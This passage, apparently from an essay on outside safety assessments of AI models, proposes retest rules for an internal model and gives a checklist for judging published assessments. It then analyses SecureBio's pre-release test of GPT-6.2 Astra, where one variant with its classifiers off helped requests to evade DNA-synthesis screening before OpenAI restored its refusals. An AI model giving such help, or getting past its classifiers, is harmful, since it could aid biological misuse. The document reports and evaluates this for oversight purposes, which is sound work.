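If the assessors hide a staged action that could have caused lasting damage, Cedar starts without the permission that made the action possible. If staff don't respond properly to the alert, Cedar doesn't work unattended. No law requires the developer to bring in outsiders before staff start using a model like this, so the developer has to write these rules into its own policy.

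A new permission, a change to the monitoring, a serious incident or a large rise in Cedar's cyber scores would each require a retest. The developer should also schedule a retest every three months in case it misses such a change, and shorten the interval if its research speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff this autumn, and concluded that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month interval covers about as much change as six months did a year earlier.

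Publishing an assessment is awkward when a model has no outside users. Anthropic redacted much of METR's review. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary. Cedar's developer could have similar reasons to keep the full report private. Without helping a rival much, it could still publish which permissions the assessors examined, which ones it withheld as a result, and whether anyone outside had verified the repairs.

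### A checklist for published assessments

Most readers see an assessment only after it is finished. These six questions help to show how much it can support:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which version did the assessors test, and when? | The report gives only the model's public name |
| How long did they have it? | The report gives a publication date but no dates of access |
| What access did they get? | Low scores come from a model that was free to refuse |
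| What changed afterwards? | The developer announces a fix that nobody outside has retested |
| Could any result have altered a decision? | The assessors reported after the developer had committed itself |
| Who controlled publication? | The developer approved the text, and nobody states what it removed |

An assessment with warning signs can still be useful, and the signs mostly show which conclusions to treat with caution. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the post was unusually frank about a failed measurement.

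### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), posted on December 2, does well on most of these questions. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on October 26. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated launch-candidate configurations on November 6 and sent its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

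The post also makes clear that all the variants shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio still had to rely on OpenAI to identify the launch candidate, as it did in its own *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which presents results for the checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report. That is more than twice as long as it had for GPT-5.5, which it could use only from April 2 to April 9, but less than the EU's 20 business days. It had the launch-candidate configurations for only about the last week.

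The access suited SecureBio's questions. One variant had no biological safeguards, so it showed what the model could do. Another had its classifiers switched off but kept the model's own refusals, and others had the full production safeguards. With its classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw mixed changes and no distinct step up in ability. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they don't measure how much help an ordinary user would get.

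Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The most important finding came from a SecureBio test that checks whether an agent will help someone evade that screening. With classifiers off, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, though SecureBio points out that this help could still transfer to dangerous sequences.

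After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had blocked all the requests, so the flaw would mainly have mattered if someone got past the classifiers or if OpenAI switched them off for a trusted user. Alder's plan includes a check for regressions because of cases like this, in which a model's abilities hardly change but one of its safeguards almost disappears.

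The assessment therefore led OpenAI to change a safeguard before release, which can't be shown of many assessments. It is less clear whether any result could have stopped the release. OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months earlier, but for a different kind of problem, and it fixed this flaw before it had to decide whether to stop the release.

SecureBio's general policy is that developers can't remove unfavourable findings from what it publishes, and it promises to disclose any funding for an assessment. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but that SecureBio kept control of its methods.

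The post's summary doesn't explain how OpenAI restored the model's own refusals if every variant used the same checkpoint. The method matters because an attacker might get around new instructions more easily than further training. A perfect score on the test that exposed the flaw also can't show that the repair works on different requests. SecureBio's policy is to keep some tasks private, and the updated variant's results on tasks like those would be better evidence. Readers could look for the repair method and any such results in the full technical report, which contains all the benchmark results and methods.

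OpenAI's own account is also inconclusive. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the company says it adjusted the refusal boundaries after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. The passage doesn't mention SecureBio or give a date, so it may describe this repair or a different one.

SecureBio's final report also couldn't cover anything OpenAI changed in the four days before release. Outsiders can't easily check the effect of such changes on the public product, because its classifiers would block the requests before anyone saw how the model responds. For SecureBio to check, OpenAI would have to give it the released version with the classifiers switched off.
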